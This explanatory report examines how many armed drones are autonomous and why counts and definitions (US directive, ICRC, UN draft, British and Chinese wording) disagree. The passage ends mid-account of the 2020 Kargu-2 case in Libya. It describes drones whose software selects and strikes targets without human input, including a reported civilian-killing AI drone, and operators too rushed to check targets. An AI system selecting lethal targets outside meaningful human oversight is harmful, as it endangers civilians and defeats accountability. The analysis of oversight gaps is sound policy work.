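# How many armed drones are autonomous, and why the public counts of drones, strikes and targets disagree

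## What armed drones are and what a count of them can mean

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. The MQ-9 Reaper, an American model with a wingspan of about 20 metres, takes off from a runway, fires missiles and returns to land. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, often a quadcopter small enough for a rucksack, flies an explosive charge into a target such as a truck and is destroyed. A total for "armed drones" counts both types.

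Governments and independent researchers have no agreed worldwide figure for how many armed drones exist, or for how many choose their own targets. The closest thing to an official count is the UN Register of Conventional Arms. According to *Armed uncrewed systems*, a page by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), states are asked to report their international arms transfers from the previous year to the register. It therefore omits drones that a country builds and uses itself. The count also depends on the definition. UNRIC, a UN information centre, wrote in October 2026 that there is no commonly agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Counting every drone whose software can steer the last stretch of an attack gives a far larger number than counting only those whose software picks the target.

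Armed drones first made headlines with strikes in Afghanistan in October 2001 and in Yemen in November 2002, as Krähenmann and Dvaladze recount in *Humanitarian Concerns raised by the Use of Armed Drones*. For the rest of that decade, a handful of states flew a few hundred large armed drones in all, each of which cost millions of dollars and served for years. The scale changed in Ukraine, whose forces used drones for reconnaissance from 2014 and were dropping explosives from them by 2015, according to *Game of drones*, a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, drones became more like ammunition, and Ukraine made about 2.2 million of all types in 2024, many of them in home workshops.

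### The kinds of armed drone

The Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 are medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, reusable aircraft that stay up for about a day. A crew on the ground flies each one over a radio or satellite link, watches its video and releases its missiles or bombs.

A loitering munition circles an area until a target appears, then dives on it, destroying itself. An operator usually watches the video and approves the dive, though some models can home in on a radar signal unaided.

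One-way attack drones fly long distances to a target and explode there. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia also builds. In its basic form, the crew loads coordinates before launch and the autopilot follows them by satellite navigation, without a pilot. UNODA treats "loitering munitions" and "one-way drones" as synonyms, although a Shahed on a preset route does not loiter. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter in the Stockholm peace institute's yearbook, finds that better guidance and engines are making one-way attack drones more like short-range missiles.

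FPV drones are the cheapest and most numerous. The pilot steers using the view from the drone's own camera, generally over a radio link. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), notes that people with no flight training can fly them, and that their low-resolution cameras often make it hard to tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Russian and Ukrainian jammers attack the radio link, and OSW cites an estimate that jamming stopped up to 75% of all drones both sides used in 2024.

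Armies can avoid jamming by controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which unwinds from a spool on the drone and carries commands and video without a radio signal. The cable reduces the drone's payload and agility. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that cable-guided drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Armies can also install software that finishes the attack if the link is lost. Jamming therefore pushes armies both towards autonomy and towards cables, which keep a pilot in control until impact. A rise in the number of drones is, by itself, weak evidence of a rise in autonomous ones.

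These categories are loose. Ukrainian units also fly multicopter bombers, which drop their load and return. *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025), from the Kyiv research centre KSE Institute, lists them as a separate category, but a mechanic can turn one FPV airframe into a bomber, a self-destroying attack drone, a scout or a radio relay by swapping parts. Governments also sort drones differently. The Pentagon has its own official categories, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), while Ukraine's military sorts by frame, payload and above all propeller diameter.

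The German government, as quoted in the German arms-control publication CNTR Monitor, describes loitering munitions as single-use and unmanned systems as generally reusable. By that definition, an FPV drone that is destroyed in its own attack is ammunition, and an inventory of German "drones" could leave it out. CNTR Monitor adds that states rarely choose such technical definitions without a political motive.

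### One attack in five steps

In any drone attack, a person or a machine has to search an area, recognise what is in it, select one object or place to attack, approach it, and strike. Whether a drone is remotely piloted or autonomous depends on which of these five jobs people do and which machines do.

| Step | Remotely piloted | Sent to fixed coordinates | Terminal guidance | Autonomous target selection |
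|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Pilot, by camera | Planners, before launch | Pilot | Software, in an area that people chose |
| Recognise | Pilot | Planners | Pilot, sometimes with software prompts | Software |
| Select | Pilot | Planners | Pilot, who locks on | Software |
| Approach | Pilot | Autopilot | Software | Software |
| Strike | Pilot | Fuse, at the coordinates | Software steers to impact | Software steers to impact |

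*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account of these jobs in practice. It draws on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officers.

In a remotely piloted attack, a person does all five. FPV pilots told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, and that even very skilled pilots succeed only 30 to 50% of the time. The video can lag by two or three seconds, the target moves, and jamming is often worst near the target.

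When a drone flies to fixed coordinates, people do the first three jobs before launch. Ukraine's long-range drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints, which planners lay out to avoid Russian air defences. When satellite navigation fails, an onboard computer compares the camera picture with stored satellite and terrain data. An operator of one such drone, the Lyutyi, described a planning document of 15 to 20 pages that set out the mission minute by minute. None of this software chooses a target, so a drone with only coordinates to follow hits the location even if the target has gone. The Lyutyi only partly fits the column, because its operators mostly fly the final approach by hand.

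With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and software flies the final approach. CSIS describes VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system. The pilot flies to the area and looks for a target on the video feed. If jamming cuts the link on the way, a cruise mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it is past the jamming. Once the pilot locks onto a target, the software flies the drone into it without further input, though the pilot can still adjust the aim while the link lasts. A rival module from The Fourth Law, which costs about $50 to $100, works with a single switch, after which one algorithm tracks the target and another flies the drone. With either system, the pilot may have no control over the drone in its last seconds.

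Recognition software blurs this distinction a little. CSIS divides the technique into detecting, classifying and tracking an object, which largely covers the first two jobs and provides the information needed for the approach. When a program marks a tank on the pilot's screen, the software recognises the tank but the pilot still selects the target. If the program's output goes directly to the lock, no person selects the target. This change may need no extra hardware, so the difference between terminal guidance and autonomous target selection can be a software setting.

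CSIS, whose account covers the war up to about the end of 2024, found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that it would call fully autonomous. That finding is now out of date. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, describes an attack in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 with a Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone. The drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage said the operators had sent it towards an area and an experimental AI system on board did the targeting.

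The type of drone alone does not determine how an attack should be counted. Moroziuk (2026), in *Very difficult to defeat*, described a Russian strike on a Kyiv business centre in September 2026 with a Geran-5, a jet-powered relative of the Shahed. A pilot steered it live. According to Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, a second jet drone circled nearly three kilometres above, relayed the radio signal and filmed the result. A source in Ukraine's defence ministry told Moroziuk that such drones now work "essentially like FPV" ones.

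An attack can also move between columns. On 2 December 2026, Russia sent 29 jet-powered drones at Kyiv and its suburbs. In NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), Beskrestnov attributes the scattered damage to Ukrainian jammers, which he says cut off both satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones fell back on their onboard systems to find targets. If he is right, one model could appear in three columns of the table within a few months, and a single drone could move from one column to another in mid-flight. Anyone counting autonomous drones would then have to specify whether they mean drones that can select a target or only drones that did.

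### What gets counted

Published figures are counts of at least eight different things: types of drone, countries that have them, drones ordered, drones made, drones held, drones launched, hits, and people killed. Converting one count into another requires information that is often missing.

Counts of types and countries are the easiest to compile but the least related to the number of drones. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces fly more than 250 models, some of them probably in small batches, while several hundred Reapers count as one type. In a list of countries, a state with six TB2s counts as much as Ukraine. Watts and Bode catalogued loitering munitions and their automated functions model by model, but they warn in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions* that the entries should be read as "indicative rather than definite".

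Even careful reports can give different numbers for drones ordered and drones produced. For 2024, OSW reports government contracts for 1.6 million drones and production of about 2.2 million. Both figures can be correct, because volunteers also raise money to buy drones, and factories can deliver late. CSIS gives "nearly 2 million" for the same year, in one passage as the number Ukraine built and in another as the number it contracted.

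Imports make the drones even harder to count. CSIS estimates that 96.2% of the drones Ukraine's forces used in 2024 were made domestically, while OSW finds from customs records that nearly 600,000 light drones arrived from China. The two figures can't describe the same set of drones. Perhaps the percentage leaves out commercial quadcopters, which enter as ordinary goods and which soldiers may later arm.

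Drones made and drones launched are just as easy to confuse. In late August 2026 President Zelensky called for an increase in long-range drones from about 300 a day to 1,000. The weekly newsletter *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reported these as drones used in strikes on Russia. The Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi headlined its report *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026), but its summary gives 300 and 1,000 as daily production. Production and launches may be close over a few months, because a country at war tends to launch the drones it builds, but they can differ on any given day.

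Drones held are a stock, the number in existence at one moment. Drones made, ordered or launched are flows, so many per month or year. For an aircraft that lasts for decades the stock is the natural thing to count. For a weapon that lasts two weeks it tells the reader very little. OSW estimates that one Ukrainian brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and needs about 2,500. Suppose a brigade got all 2,500 and flew each one about half a month after it arrived. When arrivals and losses balance,

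drones held = arrivals per month × months each one lasts = 2,500 × 0.5 = 1,250.

Over a year the brigade would receive 30,000 drones and lose about as many, but it would have only about 1,250 in stock on any day. An air force that buys ten MALE drones a year and keeps each for 20 years ends up holding 200. The brigade therefore receives 3,000 times as many drones a year as the air force but holds only about six times as many. If deliveries stopped, the brigade would run out of drones in weeks, while the air force would still be flying some of its drones ten years later.

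Converting a count of launches into a count of hits requires the success rate, which terminal guidance changes. If each drone hits with probability p, a hit takes 1/p drones on average. CSIS reports that guidance software raises the rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, and that units then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. A thousand hits would take 8,000 launches at a 12.5% success rate but about 1,300 at 75%. Some of the people CSIS interviewed sell the modules, so the reported gain may be too high. Even with a smaller gain, launches could fall while hits rose, and anyone who estimated launches from hits using an old rate would get far too high a number.

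A drone can also hit its target without destroying it. OSW estimates that 60 to 80% of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets, partly because of armour. The number of deaths per hit varies too. The 29 drones that attacked Kyiv on 2 December killed nine people in total, while the one Molniya in Zaporizhzhia killed three.

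## Where the line between remotely piloted and autonomous is drawn

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on whether a person selects the target or activates software that selects it. They differ on what counts as selecting and how capable the software must be, and a small difference in wording can change whether a whole class of drones qualifies as autonomous.

In a March 2025 CSIS study of the Ukrainian battlefield, Kateryna Bondar found that Ukraine had no legal definition of "autonomous" and that people there used the word interchangeably with "unmanned". *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 CSIS paper by Bondar and Matt Mande, describes Ukraine's targeting software but mentions no Ukrainian definition. Since the paper is mainly about American policy, the omission is only weak evidence that Ukraine still has none.

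### The American definition

The most detailed official definition is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. A weapon that lets an operator watch and call off the attack still counts as autonomous if it would go ahead without the operator.

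A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software can detect, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to its target. The definition explicitly includes this last function, terminal guidance. The weapon stays semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides what to attack.

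The difference between the two categories is small. The directive's glossary defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", but a semi-autonomous weapon may identify "potential targets". The label therefore depends on whether the software's output goes to a pilot or leads directly to an attack.

The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser- and wire-guided munitions. An FPV drone that a pilot flies all the way into its target closely resembles a wire-guided missile, especially if the pilot controls it through a fibre-optic cable. If it counts as one, it is neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous under the directive.

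The 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists summarised when it came out, used "a human operator", and the current wording uses "an operator". The 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so one program still cannot count as another's operator.

A larger revision is due under a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September. That week the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* argued that building human control into the weapons would matter more than defining them. As of early December, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

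### In, on and out of the loop

Journalists and campaigners more often talk about a "loop", the chain of decisions that leads to an attack. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorted weapons by a person's role in that loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without any human input.

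These terms only roughly match the Pentagon's. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* paired "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised autonomous ones. Officials also mix the two vocabularies. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, a Pentagon official explains that the directive keeps a human "in the loop". That phrase does not appear in the directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

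The directive also does not forbid weapons that select their own targets. It requires senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. According to Lawfare, a website on national security law, the belief that the directive bans certain weapons is widespread, even inside the Defense Department.

### The Red Cross, the UN draft and narrower definitions

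Under the definition the ICRC adopted in 2021, a weapon is autonomous if, after a person activates it, it triggers a strike itself when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. The sophistication of the sensor doesn't matter, so the definition covers both a munition that dives on any radar signal of a certain kind and a drone with AI image recognition.

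The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty through which states restrict particular weapons. Diplomats have worked from a "rolling text", a draft that the chair keeps revising. Versions from 2024 and 2025 describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target without a person intervening in those tasks. In September 2025, 42 states said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

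A week of talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. States instead gave themselves two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries would keep talking until 2028. Days earlier, Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, had reported that the United States was also set to resist binding rules. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a negotiation.

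The draft definition therefore has no legal force, and any state can reopen it.

Britain once had a far narrower definition. Its 2017 military doctrine on unmanned aircraft reserved "autonomous" for a system that can understand "higher-level intent" and choose for itself among alternative courses of action to achieve it. The doctrine called simpler machines "automated". A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that this put Britain out of step with other governments, and in 2023 another Lords committee found that the defence ministry had no operational definition at all. British policy now focuses on the people involved. The current standard is "appropriate human oversight", from rules the ministry issued in November 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education.

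In 2018 China proposed a still narrower definition. It covered only weapons that were lethal, worked without human intervention through the whole process, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and learned in ways that exceeded human expectations, so it would exclude a drone with a working abort button.

### Six weapons under five definitions

The table applies five of these definitions to the same six weapons. The entries are readings of the wording, and officials might rule otherwise.

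| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | UN draft, 2024–25 | British doctrine, 2017 | *Losing Humanity* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone, radio-piloted | Outside its scope | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | In the loop |
| FPV drone, fibre-optic | Outside its scope | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | In the loop |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Arguable | Not autonomous | In the loop |
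| One-way drone sent to coordinates | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | In the loop, before launch |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Autonomous in most uses | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Out of the loop |
| Camera drone with autonomous target selection | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous | Not autonomous | Out of the loop, or on it if someone can stop the attack |

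The two piloted FPV drones get the same result everywhere because the fibre-optic cable doesn't affect who selects the target. If a manufacturer put target-selecting software on a fibre-optic drone and the pilot let it run, that drone would belong in the bottom row.

Whether a drone with terminal guidance counts as autonomous under the UN draft is arguable because of the words "and/or". Suppose the drone's software recognises a tank, the pilot locks on, the link fails and the drone flies the rest of the way. The pilot selected the target, but if identifying and engaging are enough, the drone arguably meets the draft's description, since the software did both. A diplomat could answer that the pilot's lock is itself a human intervention. If the wording were "identify, select and engage", the drone would clearly fall outside the description.

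This ambiguity affects how real attacks are classified. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to strike airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. Because people had chosen the groups, the operation fits the American semi-autonomous category, but the "and/or" in the UN draft means it could also be called autonomous.

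A one-way drone is not autonomous under any of the five definitions, because planners chose its target location before launch. In everyday speech, people call such a drone autonomous, usually meaning that it flies itself.

Radar-seeking munitions change category the most from one definition to another. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, which since the early 1990s has been able to detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters by itself. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Under the British doctrine it is only automated, because responding to a type of signal doesn't require understanding anyone's intent. The American classification also depends on how a crew uses the weapon. Under the Pentagon's directive, a homing munition that locks on after launch can count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that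 the seeker will encounter only targets an operator has selected. A Harpy sent against one known radar site might qualify, but one sent to circle a region and attack any radar that came on would be autonomous.

The camera drones in the bottom row raise the most concern. They include the Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as an autonomous loitering munition, and probably the Molniya that struck Zaporizhzhia, if the investigators are right about its software. Only the British wording excludes this type from the autonomous category. None of the six weapons is autonomous under the British doctrine, two are under the American and ICRC definitions, and two or three are under the UN draft. A Ukrainian speaker who uses "autonomous" to mean "unmanned" would count all six.

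### Picking an area or a kind of target

Someone who launches a drone that chooses its own target has still decided where it will search and for how long, and usually what sort of object it may attack. The hardest question in the American text is whether those decisions amount to selecting the target.

The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and leave the drones to attack its members. A general class of target or a particular model of tank does not qualify. A weapon ordered to hit six particular tanks on a road is therefore semi-autonomous, while one ordered to hit any T-72 in a given valley is autonomous, even if the valley contains the same six tanks.

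Just Security describes a case that falls between these. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Doing so would arguably break the link to the human decision, and it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for a mistake.

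Some arithmetic helps explain why the delay matters. A tank moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers nearly 7 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. Suppose other tanks of the same type stand at random across the region, one for every two square kilometres on average. The chance that a searched area contains none of them is

P(no other tank) = e^(−A/2),

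where A is the area in square kilometres. If the drone searches a patch of 0.2 square kilometres around a fresh sighting, the chance is about 90%, and the operator has in effect chosen the tank. At 4 square kilometres it is about 14%, and at 140 it is practically zero. The drone and its software are identical in all three cases. The American rule for homing munitions requires procedures that maximise this kind of probability, but it sets no minimum.

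The ICRC's definition applies more clearly to the wide search, because the user does not know which tank the drone will hit, or where. It applies less clearly to the small patch, where the drone still attacks whatever matches its profile but the user knows almost exactly what that will be.

### Functions that can be switched off

Many drones have more than one operating mode. The word "can" in the American definition refers to what a weapon is able to do. On that reading, a drone with a target-selecting mode is autonomous even while its crew leaves the mode off. The Department of Defense applies this reading when it decides which weapons need senior approval, since the rule covers those "with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes of operation". However, the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intention, since it covers those without any mode in which they are "intended" to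 function autonomously.

Just Security reads the definition differently, treating a weapon as fully autonomous if it is able and authorised to select and attack targets alone. Its main example is the Altius, a family of drones made by the American company Anduril. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator "on the loop", meaning the drone could complete a whole mission under a person's supervision. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still has to make the final decision when an Altius finds a possible target. The Altius could therefore count as autonomous based on its capability, but it is semi-autonomous in the way its users reportedly run it.

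The Turkish Kargu-2 raised the same problem in Libya. A 2021 UN report described its use against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and drone, which led some analysts to call it fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out precision strikes. The dispute is partly about what happened and partly about what counts as autonomous. Even a reliable account of what the drone could do would not show how its crew had set it.

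The American rules also account for changes to a drone's status after delivery. A new target-selecting algorithm on an existing drone can trigger another senior review, and commanders need specific permission to use a weapon in an autonomous way that has not been approved. Where front-line units reprogram drones themselves, the number of weapons approved for autonomous use could soon differ from the number whose software makes them capable of it.

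### Approving faster than anyone can check

A person can be formally in the loop and contribute almost nothing. This is rarely a problem with FPV drones today because each strike takes several people. CSIS counts three to six, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander. Developers want one person to oversee several drones instead, and Anduril, for example, describes teams of autonomous drones under one human operator.

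Suppose one operator supervises 12 drones, and each one flags a possible target once a minute. The operator then has

60 seconds ÷ (12 drones × 1 target a minute) = 5 seconds per target.

If the video lags by two or three seconds, as Ukrainian pilots told CSIS it does, the operator has little time to tell an ambulance from an armoured vehicle. Even if the operator approved all 12 every minute, the system would still be semi-autonomous under the American text, because a person selected each target.

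Whether a drone is labeled semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on whether it attacks by default. In approval mode, the drone is semi-autonomous because it attacks only if the operator presses a button. In veto mode, it is autonomous because it attacks unless the operator presses one. An operator with no time to check the targets will tend to approve every attack in approval mode and stop none in veto mode, so the drone hits the same targets either way. The 2012 report *Losing Humanity* partly addresses this by treating a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop, but it does not state how much supervision is enough.

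Other standards are no more exact. The directive requires clear displays, feedback on the system's status and a way to switch functions off, but no minimum time for a decision. The US delegation to the UN explained in 2016 that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the situation. Congress may try to define the phrase more precisely. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill from June 2026 that would require weapons to allow for human supervision and let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Attention is harder to require by law, and an officer can be responsible for 12 strikes a minute without having looked at any of them.

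### The case for a broad definition and the case for a narrow one

The ICRC favours a definition that covers simple machines as well as sophisticated ones. It reasons from the laws of war, which require the people who plan and carry out an attack to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the harm to civilians. Both are hard to do without knowing what a weapon will hit, or when, whether it is triggered by a radar signal or a neural network. A broad definition also lets a treaty cover weapons that already exist, and it will not go out of date whenever the software improves. But it includes missile-defence systems that many armies have used for decades and will not give up, so the ICRC does not propose banning everything the definition covers. It recommends prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricting the others.

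*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper by Bondar and Mande, proposes broadening the American definition in another direction. It argues that the decision to kill is moving out of the drone and into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. It would therefore define an autonomous weapon system as any "agent", whether built into a munition or running as command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The broader definition is partly meant to improve accountability, but the paper also urges the United States to experiment with autonomy sooner, so a broad definition can serve people who want more such weapons as well as people who want fewer.

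Under this proposal, the one-way drone in the table could change category without itself changing. If planners chose its coordinates, a person selected the target, but if command software chose them and launched the drone, the whole arrangement would be autonomous. Counting would get harder, since one program might direct thousands of drones that each only fly to a point. The paper stretches its proposal by extending the directive's scope to any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". Read literally, that could include a program that plans routes or schedules ammunition deliveries.

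Supporters of a narrow definition want to keep the term for machines that make something like a human decision. Defensive systems have to react to incoming missiles faster than a person can, and classing them with drones that hunt for people makes a ban harder to agree on. A narrow definition also restricts governments very little. Under its 2017 wording, Britain could oppose autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owned, and China could have supported a ban on its 2018 terms and kept every drone that could be switched off. But a ban on those terms would not cover the Harpy or the V2U.

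Some writing that starts from the broad sense of "autonomous" also uses the narrow one. *Defining Autonomy* adopts the directive's test, but its survey of the battlefield says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that receives a goal, then plans its own route, finds the target and chooses how to strike. Later the paper describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if "autonomous" means something different in each. Manufacturers also have reasons to vary the term. Just Security points out that they will often describe a product in whatever words win the contract.

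The United States defines autonomous weapons fairly broadly but sets fairly light requirements for them. Its directive exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching warships, is one example. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for letting officials waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". It also cited a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. American ships were carrying Phalanx guns at the time, so a count based on reviews would have wrongly put the number of autonomous weapons at zero.

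## How investigators find out whether a drone chose its own target

Whether a drone counts as autonomous depends on what its software did in the last minutes of a flight, which outsiders rarely get to see. The drone usually destroys itself, the side that launched it seldom discusses its programs, and a dive looks much the same from the ground whether a person or software is steering. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn said in a 2021 article from The Verge that a Turkish model, the Kargu-2, used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the ICRC's website, reprints the article.

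Investigators therefore work from wreckage, from video, and from what operators and manufacturers tell them.

### Following a mark and recognising an object

Two types of program can steer a drone into a target without a pilot, but only one of them can choose the target.

Tracking software follows something that a person has marked. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian example, a small add-on module called Underdog. The pilot moves a square cursor over a vehicle or building on the screen and chooses "pixel lock". The program then looks for the marked patch in each new camera picture and steers towards it, without needing to identify what it shows. In one field test, when the pilot swung the camera round, the software offered him a lock on the van he was sitting in. The drone also dived repeatedly at a moving car, however the driver turned.

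*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, CSIS, 2026) describes similar software on Russia's mass-produced Molniya drones. Once the operator has locked on, the program follows a moving shape that stands out from its background, without classifying the shape as an armoured vehicle or anything else.

With recognition software, people choose the kind of object to attack in advance, and the drone selects the individual target. Developers train the software on thousands of pictures until it can identify objects such as trucks or storage tanks in new ones. For each camera picture it produces a list, such as "storage tank, 90% match; truck, 60% match", and a further rule determines which item to attack. The founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, told The New York Times that its software could search for a stationary target such as an oil tank, identify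 it and hit it without a pilot.

A drone can carry both recognition software, which finds an object, and tracking software, which follows it. A pilot may still make the final choice, so finding recognition software in a wreck does not show who chose the target. The table lists what an examiner would expect to find for each of five ways of aiming.

| How the drone aims | Who picks the object | Radio or cable link | Computer that processes video | List of object kinds to attack |
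|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot flies it to impact | Pilot | Yes | Not needed | No |
| Flies to coordinates, comparing the ground with stored pictures | Planners | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Tracks a patch that the pilot marked | Pilot | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recognises objects, and the pilot approves one | Pilot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognises objects and attacks one | Software | Not needed | Yes | Yes |

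An examiner who finds a computer and a list of object types in a drone, but no link, has good grounds for putting it in the bottom row. If any one of these findings is missing, the drone usually fits at least one other row as well.

### What a wreck, a video or a witness can establish

If a drone has no control antenna, no modem (the part that connects it to a mobile phone network) and no spool of fibre-optic cable, nobody could steer it, approve its target or call it off after launch. Examiners have to check for the cable because a cable-guided drone needs no control antenna. But having no link to a pilot does not show that a drone chose its own target, since a basic Shahed has no such link and only flies to coordinates.

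Finding a link proves even less, because an operator might use it to fly the drone, approve a target or only watch.

A drone's onboard computer shows what the drone could have done. The same small board can compare the ground with stored pictures, track a marked patch or recognise objects. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first confirmed Shahed with a camera, an AI module and radio control to 19 June 2025, but those parts do not show which of the three jobs the computer was doing.

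The absence of a suitable computer is more informative than its presence. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertised AI assistance for its Orion drone in 2021, but Ukrainian specialists who examined downed Orions found none of the advanced computing hardware that onboard AI typically needs. Bondar concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with some automated help.

The best evidence is readable code. Stored pictures of terrain show how the drone navigated, and a list of object types shows what it would attack. Explosions, fire and encryption often prevent examiners from reading the code and stored data. Even complete code shows only what the drone would do in a given situation, so an examiner would need a record of its last flight to learn which object it picked.

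Video shows one real attack, but only from the outside. Specialists look for corrections typical of a human pilot, or for mistakes a person would be unlikely to make. If footage from the drone's own camera runs to the last second, a link was probably working and a pilot could have been steering. If the picture cuts out early, a pilot may still have chosen the target. The New York Times reports that Underdog's lock worked from 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 72 seconds to cover that distance, so a person can choose the target more than a minute before impact.

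Operators can describe how a target was selected, which the wreck and video don't show. A Ukrainian pilot with the call name Lipa let a New York Times reporter follow his attack on a warehouse with a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Lipa and his navigator compared the camera picture with a map, agreed on the building and flipped a switch. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit the wall. The wreck and video alone would show that the drone had finished the attack without a link, but not that two people had picked the building.

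Manufacturers know their software best, but they also have the most to gain from overstating what it can do. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeats a Ukrainian drone maker's claim to New Scientist that, about two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. If the claim is accurate, the attack predates every documented Russian case. But the claim rests on the manufacturer's word, and the journal adds "if true".

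### The Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

The most famous claim that a drone hunted people by itself comes from a report on arms smuggling by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The panel was monitoring the UN arms embargo during a civil war between the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, which Turkey backed, and the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It listed the Kargu-2, a quadcopter loitering munition from the Turkish company STM, as an embargo breach because it found that Turkey had supplied the weapon, a transfer identified on 27 May 2020.

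The famous passage is in the panel's account of the Tripoli government's offensive, which began in late March 2020. The panel writes that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. The next sentence describes the autonomous systems as programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which the panel calls a "fire, forget and find" capability.

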